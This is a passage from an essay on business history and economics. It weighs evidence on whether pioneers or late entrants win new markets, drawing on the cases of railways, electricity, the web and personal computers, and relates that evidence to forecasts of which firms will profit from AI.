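The newcomers that kept their profits for decades had some protection besides surprise. Microsoft supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer and was free to sell it to other manufacturers. Their machines could run the same programs, so more people bought them, and more programmers wrote for Microsoft's system. This is a *network effect*, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. IBM had entered late and quickly taken a large part of the market, and Teece thought at the time that it "may have irreversibly eclipsed Apple". But IBM didn't control the software or the processor that made computers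 compatible, and in 2004 it agreed to sell its personal-computer business to Lenovo.

Scale protected the survivors in container shipping. Maersk and Evergreen became very large by consolidating a business in which few other firms could afford the ships. Legal rights can also protect profits. Pfizer found an unforeseen use for a heart drug and sold it as Viagra in the United States for almost twenty years before cheap copies arrived, although rival drugs took part of the market from 2003. At the profit and interest rate used above, twenty years of complete protection would be worth about $865 million, more than twice as much as five years.

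These cases are famous and chosen with hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate how much a few years of surprise improve a firm's chances. They do show that surprise alone is not enough. Apple used the years before IBM's arrival to find customers and raise $100 million. Lyft and Sidecar had only about a year before Uber copied them, too little time for either to build a lead that Uber couldn't overcome by spending money.

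Neumann expects AI to follow the pattern of the shipping container. He thinks a few large companies will own the models and most of the gains will go to customers and to businesses that use AI to cut their costs, because this time everyone saw the technology coming.

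## Whether early or late entrants win

Since the 1980s, researchers in marketing and management have studied hundreds of markets to find out whether early or late entrants do better. They still disagree, partly because they can't agree on which firm was first. Many people who cite Uber assume that late entrants have the advantage. The cases of MITS, VisiCalc and EMI suggest the same, since all three were first to market and lost to later entrants.

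### Which firm was first

A *pioneer* is the first firm to sell in a new product category, and a *late entrant* is any firm that enters after the pioneer. An *early leader* is the firm with the largest market share when the category's sales begin to grow quickly. It is sometimes the pioneer but more often a late entrant.

Light beer can count as a win for either an early or a late entrant, depending on how "pioneer" is defined. Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer from a small Brooklyn brewer, went on sale in 1961 and disappeared after about six weeks. Miller Lite arrived in 1975 and became the market leader. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) treats Trommer's as the pioneer, so it counts light beer as a win for a firm that entered 14 years later. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) requires a pioneer to have reached a competitive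 scale, which in a national market means something like national distribution. By that rule Miller Lite was the pioneer and the early entrant won.

Robinson and his co-authors reclassified eight of Golder and Tellis's 36 categories. In some, they narrowed the category instead of requiring a minimum scale. For example, Xerox entered the copier business years after 3M, but it was the first to sell a machine that copied onto plain paper. With these changes, the number of pioneers that still led their markets rose from four to 12.

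Golder and Tellis object that if researchers may narrow categories freely, every leader becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against pioneers. Requiring a minimum scale has a similar flaw, because it leaves out firms that entered too early to grow. But without a minimum, a beer that lasted six weeks can count as a pioneer, though it reveals little about the value of being first. Uber is also hard to classify, because it was an early smartphone business but people could already book cars by telephone.

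People also forget the firms that lost. Golder and Tellis quote magazine articles from the 1960s that praised Howard Johnson's as a fabulous success and a "pioneer in restaurant franchising," which a reader today would take to mean McDonald's. Many studies of pioneers also use a database of firms' reports about themselves, in which 52 percent of the businesses called themselves pioneers.

### Reasons to expect either result

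Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, made the term "first-mover advantage" popular, although they were sceptical of much of the evidence for it. The same two researchers later gave a fuller account in a handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012). They argue that being first helps only if something stops other firms from catching up, and they give four possibilities:

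- **Learning.** The pioneer can gain experience that lowers its costs, and can sometimes keep its technology secret or patent it.
- **Scarce assets.** It can take the best locations, supplies or place in customers' minds before anyone else does.
- **Switching costs.** Customers who have trained their staff on one product, or bought software for it, are reluctant to change.
- **Network effects.** The pioneer has the first chance to build a large group of users.

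Late entrants can *free-ride*, or benefit from work the pioneer paid for, such as research and teaching customers what the product is for. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 1981 study in which copying an innovation cost about 65 percent as much as creating it. Late entrants also know more about what customers want and which designs work.

Late entrants can also benefit from the leader's inertia. A firm with expensive factories may be slow to adopt a technology that would make them obsolete, and a firm with a profitable product may not want to launch a cheaper one. Docutel pioneered the cash machine but became a minor competitor when banks began to need machines that were part of a larger computer system for moving money.

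These arguments can explain any outcome after the fact. Timing is also hard to separate from ability, because able firms may choose to enter early. Samsung became very good at making memory chips, then entered each new generation first and used the high profits from it to pay for the next. Its rivals could not have copied its success just by entering sooner.

### The evidence for pioneers

The best-known estimate of the advantage of entering a market first comes from a 1986 study by Glen Urban and three co-authors. They examined 129 brands in 36 categories of packaged goods, such as chewing gum and fabric softener. Among equally good brands with equal advertising, the *n*th to enter had a market share of roughly 1/√*n* times the pioneer's.

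In a market with four brands, the second has about 0.71 times the pioneer's share, the third 0.58 times and the fourth 0.5 times. Since the four shares must add up to 100 percent, the pioneer has about 36 percent and the others have about 25, 21 and 18 percent.

Robinson and his co-authors report that to close this gap by advertising alone, the second brand would have to spend 3.4 times as much as the pioneer for as long as they compete. A better product is more promising, but buyers who consider it would have to prefer it by a margin of 36 percent. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives an example from freeze-dried coffee, where Maxwell House's Maxim came first but Nestlé's Taster's Choice found a better position in the market and overtook it.

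*Order of Market Entry*, a 1995 review by Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban, supports the square-root rule only for packaged goods and prescription ulcer drugs. People tend to keep buying these products once they trust a brand, which is not how most people choose a new kind of software. The review also finds that pioneers' advantage slowly declines in mature markets. In one model, a second and a third brand enter 5 and 20 years after the pioneer. When the market is 25 years old, the three brands' shares, in order of entry, are 41, 36 and 24 percent, and they eventually approach 36, 33 and 31 percent.

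The evidence that pioneers have an advantage is weaker in studies of profit than in studies of market share. Robinson and his co-authors cite figures in which pioneers lost 40 cents per dollar of sales in their first four years, while early followers lost 13 cents. A separate group of pioneers, in business for five to eight years, earned 11 cents per dollar, compared with 6 cents for early followers. Lieberman and Montgomery cite later work, based on the same database, in which pioneers were more profitable for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that because their costs were higher. An investor who backs a pioneer may therefore have to fund large early losses and then sell before the advantage ends.

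### The pioneers that disappeared

Golder and Tellis suspected that earlier researchers had missed pioneers that failed. A database of existing businesses can't include a pioneer that has closed, and a successful surviving firm may sincerely believe it was first. Golder and Tellis therefore used articles and books written when each market was young to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They give detailed results for 36 of the categories.

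In those 36 categories, 47 percent of the pioneers had failed, meaning their brand was no longer on sale in the category. The average pioneer had a market share of 10 percent, and only four, or 11 percent, still led their category. Early leaders did much better. Only 8 percent had failed, their average share was 28 percent, and more than half still led their markets. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, though the average gap was five years in categories that began after the Second World War.

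Golder and Tellis were surprised by their first results, so they added 12 categories known for stable leadership and seven with a famous pioneer, such as instant cameras. They did not choose their categories to make pioneers look bad. They later extended the work to 66 markets, and they write in MarketingProfs that pioneers "mostly fail".

Golder and Tellis found that pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent, while earlier studies had put it at around 30 percent. About half of the difference arises because Golder and Tellis included pioneers that failed. Of their 36 pioneers, the 19 that survived had an average share of 19 percent, and the other 17 had a share of zero. The remaining gap, between 19 and 30 percent, probably comes from how the studies identified the pioneer.

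Comparing pioneers with early leaders is not entirely fair, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. We should therefore expect early leaders to fail less often than pioneers even if the date of entry made no difference. When an early leader entered the market, investors could not have known that it would become one.

It would be fairer to compare pioneers with ordinary entrants. Golder and Tellis studied about ten brands per category, so a brand picked at random had about a 10 percent chance of being the leader. Their pioneers led in 11 percent of categories. By this rough measure, being first made little difference. If the records omit small brands that vanished, pioneers did somewhat better than ordinary entrants. Under the definitions that Robinson and his co-authors prefer, pioneers led in a third of the categories, which would be a large advantage.

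### How the method affects the answer

In *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) compared many earlier statistical tests to see whether researchers' methods explained their results. Tests were much more likely to favour pioneers if they measured success by market share rather than profit or survival, ignored how strong the competing firms were, or studied industries that the researchers had picked individually. Tests that avoided all these practices found an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

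They also found little evidence that leaving out failed firms changes a test's result. This seems to contradict Golder and Tellis, but both can be right. Leaving out failures exaggerates how well pioneers do, but it exaggerates their relative lead over followers only if pioneers fail more often. Suppose surviving pioneers have an average share of 20 percent and surviving followers 10 percent, and half of each group has failed. Counting the failures reduces the averages to 10 and 5 percent, but pioneers still have twice the share of followers.

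Evidence on whether early or late entrants win is mixed. Lieberman and Montgomery report that a 1995 review found no relationship between order of entry and long-term survival. Some of the disagreement may arise because studies combine different kinds of product.

### When the product is really new

A purchasing manager knows what a slightly better pump is for, but may not know whether the company needs a computer. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, tests whether this difference affects a pioneer's chances of survival. It compares 184 pioneers with 298 early followers in markets for industrial goods that began with a modest improvement, and finds that the pioneers were significantly more likely to survive. It finds no such advantage for 55 pioneers over 101 early followers in markets that began with a really new product. A related study by Min,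 Kalwani and Robinson (2006) concluded that the pioneer of a really new product is often the first to fail.

The Uber analogy is about unforeseen uses. A use that surprises a market's leading firms is more likely to be really new than to be a modest improvement, and being first helps least in markets for really new uses. But some firm still has to be first, and one that waits for another to prove the idea loses the advantage of surprise.

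Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed that a pioneer's prospects depend on how fast the technology and the market are changing. When both change slowly, as with Scotch tape, the pioneer can keep its lead for a long time. When the market grows quickly but the technology is stable, as with sewing machines, the pioneer can still do well if it has enough factories and salespeople to keep up with demand. Rapid technical change is harder for pioneers to survive. Makers of early digital cameras spent heavily on models that better ones soon replaced, while the market was still growing slowly. In personal computers, the technology and the market both changed quickly, and a pioneer needed nearly every business strength at once to keep a lasting lead.

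Their scheme is plausible, but it has no precise test for "fast" and "slow", and it is easier to classify a product once we know what happened to it. Lieberman and Montgomery add that rapid improvement threatens the pioneer most when customers agree on what is better. Nearly everyone prefers a faster computer at the same price, but tastes in perfume differ, so a perfume maker can keep its customers after a rival launches a new scent.

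Network effects don't reliably protect pioneers either. *First in, First out*, a 2004 study of 45 office products and consumer durables, finds that pioneers generally survived for less time where network effects were stronger. One likely reason is that customers put off buying until they can see which product other people will choose. But stronger network effects helped pioneers last longer when products were more radical or depended heavily on technology.

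A firm can also enter too late. Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1998) found that makers of hard disk drives were more likely to survive if they entered in the few years just before a dominant design emerged. Earlier entrants often committed to a design that lost, while later ones faced rivals that already made the winning design cheaply. But people can identify a dominant design with confidence only after it has won, so this window was much harder for firms to recognize when deciding whether to enter than it is for researchers looking back.

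Rivals also appear sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations. Around 1900, the first competitor took an average of nearly 33 years to appear, but for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986 the average was 3.4 years. The shorter gap gives pioneers less time to build a lead and late entrants less time to learn from watching them.

### Experience in a neighbouring industry

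A firm's prior experience may matter more than when it enters. Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons (2000) studied the American companies that began making television sets after the Second World War, many of which already made radios. The larger and more experienced radio makers were more likely to enter television. The radio makers that entered survived longer, won larger market shares and contributed more of the industry's innovations than firms without that experience.

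Experienced radio makers tended to enter early, so a researcher who looked only at entry dates could mistake the benefit of experience for the benefit of being early. Japanese companies such as Sony and Matsushita later took much of the American market from them, but these companies were experienced electronics makers too, so neither the early nor the late winners were outsiders like Uber.

Franco and colleagues (2009) found something similar in disk drives, where only pioneers with strong technology benefited from entering early. They argue that each new generation of a product gives other firms a chance to catch up, so the advantage of having been first once doesn't last long.

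In the personal computer industry, Barry Bayus and Rajshree Agarwal (2007) found that firms from other industries were more likely to survive than startups among early entrants, but startups were more likely to survive among later entrants. They attribute part of the difference to how well firms kept up with new technology after they entered. Dell, the most famous late startup, began in 1984, nine years after the Altair, and became the world's largest maker of personal computers in 2001.

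In the late 1990s, many investors believed that an internet company had to be first and grow at any cost. Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller (2007) used business plans from the period to follow new internet companies, and found that about 48 percent survived for at least five years, which is no worse than in many other young industries. They argue that the belief in getting big fast led investors to put too much money into a few companies trying to dominate large markets, and too little into modest businesses serving small ones. However, survival is a weak measure of success, because a small firm that lasts five years may provide a good living for its founder but be a poor investment for a venture fund.

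### Evans's five cases

In the November 2025 slides for *AI Eats the World*, Evans writes that the first firm "was not the winner in PCs, browsers, search, social or smartphones". The table lists a reasonable choice of first firm and winner for each.

| Category | First | Winner | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | MITS Altair, 1975 | IBM, 1981 | 6 years |
| Web browsers | WorldWideWeb, by Tim Berners-Lee, 1990 | Microsoft's Internet Explorer, 1995 | 5 years |
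| Web search | JumpStation, 1993 | Google, 1998 | 5 years |
| Social networks | SixDegrees, 1997 | Facebook, 2004 | 7 years |
| Smartphones | IBM Simon, 1994 | Apple's iPhone, 2007 | 13 years |

Evans is right in all five cases on these choices, but several of the entries are open to dispute. IBM led the personal computer market for some years, but Microsoft, which had been there from the start, selling software for the Altair in 1975, made far more lasting profit from it. Internet Explorer later lost its lead to Google's Chrome, released in 2008. In smartphones, Apple won the profits, while phones running Google's Android, which first went on sale in 2008, won most of the unit sales. Someone who defines the category as phones with large touchscreens and downloadable apps could call Apple the pioneer, as Robinson and his co-authors do with Miller Lite.

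These winners entered after other sellers but before most customers had adopted the product. Only about one in ten mobile phones sold in 2007 was a smartphone, and in 2005, a year after Facebook began, about 5 percent of American adults used any social network. This agrees with Golder and Tellis's finding that early leaders enter some years after the pioneer but before most of the growth. These cases don't support entering a market that is already large.

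Three of the five winners were also well-established firms. IBM was the world's largest computer maker, Microsoft already supplied the software on most personal computers, and Apple had sold about 100 million iPods. The other two, Google and Facebook, were startups. People often cite late winners to encourage new companies, but these cases support at least as well Hernandez's prediction that today's technology giants will arrive late in AI and win.

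Five cases are too few to show a rule, even if we accept every entry in the table. Suppose ten firms enter each market and all have an equal chance of winning. The first entrant has a 90 percent chance of losing any one market, and there is a 59 percent chance that first entrants lose all five. Now suppose that the first entrant is three times as likely to win as each of its nine rivals, which gives it a one in four chance. First entrants would still lose all five markets about 24 percent of the time. Evans's list is therefore consistent with pioneers having no advantage or quite a large one.

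He also chose famous cases from one part of the economy, and in other cases early entrants have won. Amazon's cloud business came first and still leads. Lieberman and Montgomery call Amazon's original business the successful pioneer of internet retailing, although a smaller company, Book Stacks Unlimited, sold books online earlier.

Evans titles the slide "Early leaders often disappear", which is a different claim from saying that the first firm loses. Examples include Netscape, BlackBerry and Friendster, which Saylor Academy's *Barriers to Entry, Technology, and Timing* describes as once the largest social network in the United States. But only 8 percent of Golder and Tellis's early leaders failed. Most of their categories were household products such as chewing gum, soft drinks and dishwashers, which change far more slowly than software. Neither their result nor three or four well-known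 collapses is a good basis for predicting whether OpenAI's early lead will last.

### When to bet on each

Pioneers are most likely to succeed when their product modestly improves on something customers already understand, the technology changes slowly, and people tend to keep buying the brand they know. Being large or experienced enough to expand before rivals arrive also helps. Packaged foods and some medicines meet most of these conditions, so they provide the strongest evidence for an early advantage.

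Late entrants do better when the product is really new, its first versions are poor, and customers can easily tell that a later one is better. They need something the pioneer lacks, such as better technology, relevant experience or much more money, and they need to arrive before most customers have settled on a product.

Even where pioneers have an advantage, late entrants as a group can take most of the market. In the four-brand example, the pioneer has the largest share, but the other three together have 64 percent. With 20 brands, the same rule would give the pioneer only about 13 percent. A forecaster could then safely predict that late entrants will take most of the sales, but the pioneer is still a better bet than any one of them.

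## Railways, electricity and the web: which firms gained

Premise 3 of the analogy is that the main winners from earlier general-purpose technologies were firms that found unforeseen uses for them. Railways, electricity and the web are useful tests because people often compare AI to them and enough time has passed to see who kept the profits.

### Railways

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, paid its shareholders an average dividend of about 9.5 percent a year for fifteen years. The merchants behind it mainly wanted a cheaper way to move cotton and other goods, but at first the railway earned more from passengers than from goods. The company that built the railway therefore profited from a use it had underestimated.

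Later investors did much worse. British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, while promoters proposed thousands of miles of new line. By 1850 the shares had lost about two thirds of their value. The economic historians Brian Mitchell, David Chambers and Nick Crafts estimated that from the mid-1870s the major British companies generally earned less on their capital than investors could have expected from similarly risky investments. In the United States, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt in the depression of the 1890s. The trains usually kept running, so customers still benefited from lines whose investors had lost their money.

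Some owners still did very well. The Pennsylvania Railroad paid a dividend every year for more than a century. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who had already made a fortune in steamships, bought existing lines in the 1860s and left about $100 million when he died in 1877. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton found that American railway shares beat the country's stock market from 1900 to 2014, although railways fell from 63 percent of the market's value to less than 1 percent. An industry's share of the market can shrink while its shareholders prosper, because new industries join the market and the old one pays out its profits as dividends.

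Landowners took much of the benefit of railways. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated in 2016 that American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60 percent less without them. Farmers near a line could sell their crops in distant cities, so buyers paid more for their land.

Sears is the best-known company whose growth depended on the railways. In 1886 Richard Sears was a station agent in Minnesota when a local jeweller refused a shipment of watches, and he sold them to other agents along the line. By the early 1890s he had a partner, Alvah Roebuck, and a mail-order company that sold to farmers by catalogue. Montgomery Ward had started the same kind of business in 1872, but Sears overtook it around 1900 and later became the largest retailer in the United States. Sears was thus a new firm and a late entrant, founded about sixty years after the first American railways.

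Railway builders expected to carry factory goods to farmers, but they probably did not plan for shops without local premises. Selling by post was an old idea, however. Pryce Pryce-Jones, a Welsh draper, was already sending flannel to customers by train in the 1860s. American mail order also depended on the government, which began delivering post to farms in 1896 and parcels in 1913.

The main railways understood that they could carry chilled meat instead of live cattle, but they opposed the change. Cattle travelled east alive, so shippers paid to move the inedible parts too. In the late 1870s Gustavus Swift began slaughtering cattle in Chicago and sending the meat in refrigerated cars, about ten years after George Hammond had shipped chilled beef. The business historian Alfred Chandler describes how the main railways refused to build the cars because they had invested in cattle wagons and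 stockyards. Swift turned to the Grand Trunk, a line that carried few cattle, and became one of the country's largest meatpackers.

Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded in 1870, was probably the most profitable company that railways helped to build. It shipped so much oil that it could demand secret discounts from the railways. It profited from this bargaining position and its efficient refineries rather than from an unforeseen use of railways, since they were meant to carry heavy goods over long distances.

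### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882 to sell electric light. It soon encouraged customers to run motors as well. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that motors used power by day and lamps by night, so the same generators could earn money for more hours. By late 1886, 250 motors designed by Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, were running in American cities. The makers of electrical equipment had therefore planned early for lighting and motors, the two uses that would matter most.

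They also kept much of the profit. General Electric, which absorbed Edison's company in 1892, made up more than 2 percent of the value of the American stock market by 1910 and still did at the end of 2003, according to Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) in *General Purpose Technologies*. Its main rival, Westinghouse, went into receivership in 1907 but recovered. Edison gained less than he might have because he sold his shares to pay for an unsuccessful iron-ore business.

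Investors in power companies had mixed results. Samuel Insull merged small local utilities into large networks, which made electricity cheaper. His holding companies collapsed in 1932 and hundreds of thousands of shareholders lost heavily, but most of the local companies that supplied the power survived. State regulators set the local companies' prices, which limited what they could earn.

Factories took much longer to benefit. By Devine's figures, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when economists were asking why computers had not yet raised productivity.

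In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it in place of the steam engine and changed nothing else. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric was one of the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors at its plant in Schenectady. The last step, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts and arrange their machines in the order of the work.

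The main benefit of electric motors was higher output, which surprised many buyers. Energy usually made up between half a percent and 3 percent of a product's cost, so a factory that cut its coal use by a quarter saved less than 1 percent of its costs. But in 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same building, machines and workers. A 25 percent rise in output cuts the cost of the building, machines and workers per unit by a fifth. An engineer at a motor company admitted that his firm had sold motors on the promise of lower coal bills, and that customers had found the other savings for themselves.

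By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to take over for large tools, and some expected it for small ones too. Yet it became the usual method only after the First World War. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it didn't pay to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" built around steam or water power. Machine makers also had to redesign their tools around motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity from utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. Wages rose sharply when mass immigration from Europe ended, and businesses built many new plants in the 1920s. An investor in 1904 could have correctly predicted what the electric factory would look like but expected it about fifteen years too soon.

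Manufacturing productivity, which David and Wright measure as output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. It accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause, chiefly electrification together with changes in the labour market. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois thinks it reflects America's willingness to let new firms and methods replace old ones, rather than any one technology. Both explanations would produce gains in nearly every industry, so the breadth alone doesn't show which is right.

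The gains were spread so widely that no single user of electricity stands out as its Uber. Ford comes closest. Henry Ford founded it 21 years after Pearl Street opened, and its Highland Park plant used electric motors to keep work moving along the assembly line. But Ford owed at least as much to the petrol engine, and electrical companies had been selling factory power since the 1880s.

Aluminium fits the analogy better. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall found a cheap way to extract the metal by passing a current through its dissolved ore. The company he co-founded two years later, now Alcoa, was the only American producer of new aluminium until the Second World War. Alcoa became a large business, but never as large as General Electric.

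### The web

Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which gave the technology away in 1993. The firms that sold the equipment and connections are therefore the closest the web had to profit-making builders.

Many of the companies that built the internet's networks lost their investors' money. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, a much larger network company, followed in July. Neumann points out in an essay for Colossus that these companies and others had built too much capacity, which left plenty for later internet companies to use cheaply, much as bankrupt railways had kept serving their customers.

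Returns on shares in Cisco, which made networking equipment, depended heavily on when an investor bought. Adjusted for share splits, the price at the end of 2024 was more than 900 times the 1990 listing price, but the shares did not regain their March 2000 peak until December 2025. Of the web's two most famous application companies, Google's shares had risen less than Cisco's by the end of 2024, almost 90-fold since its 2004 listing, and Amazon's had risen more, about 2,900-fold since its 1997 listing.

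Portals, the websites where many people started when they went online, looked like the web's winners in 2000. Yahoo was worth about $125 billion that January, but Verizon bought its main business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. The portals knew that people needed to search the web, but they treated search as a supporting service and earned their money from advertisements on other pages. Excite turned down a chance to buy Google for around $1 million in 1999, and Yahoo hired Google to run its searches the following year.

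Google was late both to web search and to the advertising that made search so profitable. GoTo.com began auctioning places in its search results in 1998, and Google adopted a similar auction in 2002. By then the portals knew about this use but had badly underestimated its value. Like Uber's use of private drivers, it best fits the fourth sense of "unforeseen", a use that established firms knew about and rejected.

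Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, about three years after the web became public, and it was selling books online two years before Barnes & Noble, the leading American bookseller. Shopping by computer was already a familiar idea; CompuServe had offered an electronic shopping mall in the 1980s. Amazon's advantage came from building warehouses and a reputation while the established booksellers hesitated. Its cloud business later made it a platform owner too.

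A study that ended in 2003 would have misjudged Amazon. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent between late 1999 and 2001, and Jovanovic and Rousseau estimated that it made up only 0.14 percent of the American stock market at the end of 2003, when General Electric was fifteen times as large. By the end of 2024, Amazon made up nearly 4 percent of the market, and General Electric had split into three companies.

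### Established firms and newcomers in the stock market

Individual companies are easy to pick with hindsight, so it helps to look at all listed firms together. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, try to explain why American share prices fell so far in the early 1970s and stayed low for a decade. In their theory, investors realised that computers would make established firms' equipment and methods obsolete, so those firms' shares fell at once. The firms that would replace them were still private or didn't exist yet, so the stock market didn't include their value until they listed years later.

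The figures fit this story. American shares were worth 113 percent of the country's yearly output in 1968, 45 percent in 1974 and 132 percent in 1996. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that firms already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise from 1981 to 1996. It also reports that the worst-hit shares in 1973 and 1974 were in industries that used computers heavily, while shares in industries that used a lot of oil fell no further than others. That counts against the usual explanation for the fall, the oil crisis of 1973. Many economists have blamed at least part of the fall on inflation, which was also rising at the time.

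Newcomers' share of stock market value can also exaggerate how much established businesses lost. When investors took RJR Nabisco private in 1989, its value left the stock market, but the company went on selling cigarettes and biscuits. If a newly listed company buys an old one, the old company's value counts towards the newcomers' share. Many large firms also adapted. Shares in small companies did nearly four times as well as the S&P 500 between 1974 and 1982, but by 1990 their ratio to the index had returned to its 1968 level.

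The theory is odd support for the Uber analogy, because it assumes that investors anticipated the computer revolution by early 1973, as Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) stated in an earlier version. Neumann argues almost the reverse, that newcomers grew rich because hardly anyone noticed personal computers in the 1970s. Both could be right if investors expected computers to transform business but did not guess which kind of computer or company would do it. In that case, investors did not foresee which firms would win, which is what they most need to know.

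Jovanovic and Rousseau extended the standard database of American share prices back from 1925 to 1885, which gave them 25,319 firms. They count a technology's era as beginning when it provides 1 percent of the power or capital in the median industry. Electricity's era runs from 1894 to about 1930, when adoption levelled off, and the computer's begins in 1971.

Newly listed firms, many of them young, made up an unusually large part of the market's value between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. Jovanovic and Rousseau find in *Why Wait?* that companies listing at the end of the nineteenth century were about as young as those listing a century later. Intel listed four years after its founding and Amazon three, whereas Procter & Gamble took 92 years. In the 1920s, however, the average age of newly listed firms was rising, even though many factories were still switching to electric motors.

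The largest companies were also replaced more quickly in both eras. Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked the average age of the largest firms whose combined value equalled 5 percent of national output. If the same firms stay on top, the average rises by one year every year. It did so for two decades after the Great Depression, but it stayed flat or fell during much of the electric and computer eras.

Jovanovic and Rousseau's more direct tests give the analogy little support. Industries with more new listings did not adopt electricity or computers significantly more than other industries. Small companies outperformed large ones by about 7.5 percent a year over the whole period, but they did no better than usual in the two technological eras, which Jovanovic and Rousseau call puzzling.

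They also tested whether older firms did worse in industries where computers became important. Suppose computers later made up a tenth of an industry's capital, and two firms in it started with the same share price, but one had been listed for 30 years longer. Their estimates for 1971 to 1990 imply that the older firm's share price would end up about 24 percent lower. But their estimate for 1971 to 1975 shows the opposite effect, and the model for 1971 to 1990 explains less than 1 percent of the differences between firms. For the 1890s, they had only 56 firms and found no significant effect.

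New firms can create value that lasts. Jovanovic reports that companies that joined the stock market in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, more than those from any other decade before the 1960s. In a study of the largest American firms, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) find that the biggest manufacturers of the early 1900s, the mid-1900s and today mostly date from around 1900. The particular companies have changed, however, so an investor could pick the right generation of firms and still choose the wrong companies from it. The largest service firms mostly began in the 1970s and 1980s.

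None of this evidence records what anyone expected a technology to be used for, so a new company that made a cheaper machine for running payrolls counts the same as one that invented the spreadsheet. The data can show that newcomers gained, but finding out whether they did so through unforeseen uses would require studying the companies one by one.

### Carlota Perez's waves

Many forecasts of when AI's winners will appear rely on the economist Carlota Perez. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* divides the period since 1771 into five revolutions, each lasting about half a century. Neumann describes four phases in each:

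- **Irruption:** a few enthusiasts experiment with the technology while most people ignore it.
- **Frenzy:** investors pour in money, often far too much, and a crash follows.
- **Synergy:** companies turn what the boom built into products for a wide public.
- **Maturity:** growth slows, and established firms absorb most new ideas.

Perez dates the computer revolution from Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Its frenzy ended with the crash of 2000, so Neumann places AI in the maturity phase, when newcomers have poor prospects. Perez herself wrote in 2024 that AI belongs to the computer revolution. Someone who thinks AI began a sixth revolution in 2022 could use the same theory to predict a crash followed by the rise of great new application companies. The theory therefore supports opposite advice depending on the starting date, which people usually agree on only decades later.

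Critics doubt that long waves exist in a usable form. In 1983 Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued that a theory of long waves must explain why innovations arrive in clusters, why the timing is regular, how one cluster moves the whole economy and why the cycle repeats, and that existing theories had failed to do so. There are also only five cases, and researchers draw the boundaries differently. Jovanovic and Rousseau treat electrification as one era, while Perez divides those years between a revolution in steel and heavy engineering and another in oil and cars. David and Wright make the related complaint that economists have listed more general-purpose technologies than history could contain.

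*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, by Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi, suggests that investors can't predict when a frenzy will end. It models a technology whose productivity is uncertain. At first so few firms use the technology that its failure would hurt only their owners. As it spreads, everyone's wealth comes to depend on it, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by owning other things. They demand a higher return for bearing that risk, so share prices fall even if everyone has acted rationally. In this model a bubble can be recognised only afterwards. The model's predictions fit American railways from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005.

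In 2000 Jovanovic wrote that, if history repeated itself, the next major technology would arrive in about 2040, but ChatGPT came out in 2022.

### Six technologies compared

The table adds personal computers, containers and smartphones to the three cases above. The technologies in it are often compared with AI and have had at least fifteen years to produce winners. Choosing cases this way favours famous successes, so the table can't show how often each claim holds across technologies in general. "Winners" are the firms that appear to have made the most profit from the technology over the long run, and "makers" include platform owners.

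| Technology | Main winners | Users beat makers? | Late beat early? | Unforeseen uses beat foreseen ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Standard Oil, the strongest railways | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Electricity | General Electric | No | No | No |
| Containers | Walmart, IKEA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Personal computers | Microsoft, Intel | No | No | Yes |
| Web | Google, Amazon | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
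| Smartphones | Apple, Google | No | Yes | No |

Several of these entries are debatable. If Ford counts as a user of electricity, users may have done better than makers in electricity too. General Electric's founders entered after the first sellers of electric arc lamps, though before most other firms. Walmart and IKEA owe much of their success to things other than containers, and Standard Oil moved more and more of its oil by pipeline.

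The personal computer is the hardest case to classify. If the technology is the computer, Microsoft was a platform owner and counts as a maker. If it is the microprocessor, which Intel designed for calculators, Microsoft was a user that prospered from a use Intel had not planned. Microsoft was early in either case, since it was selling software for the Altair in 1975.

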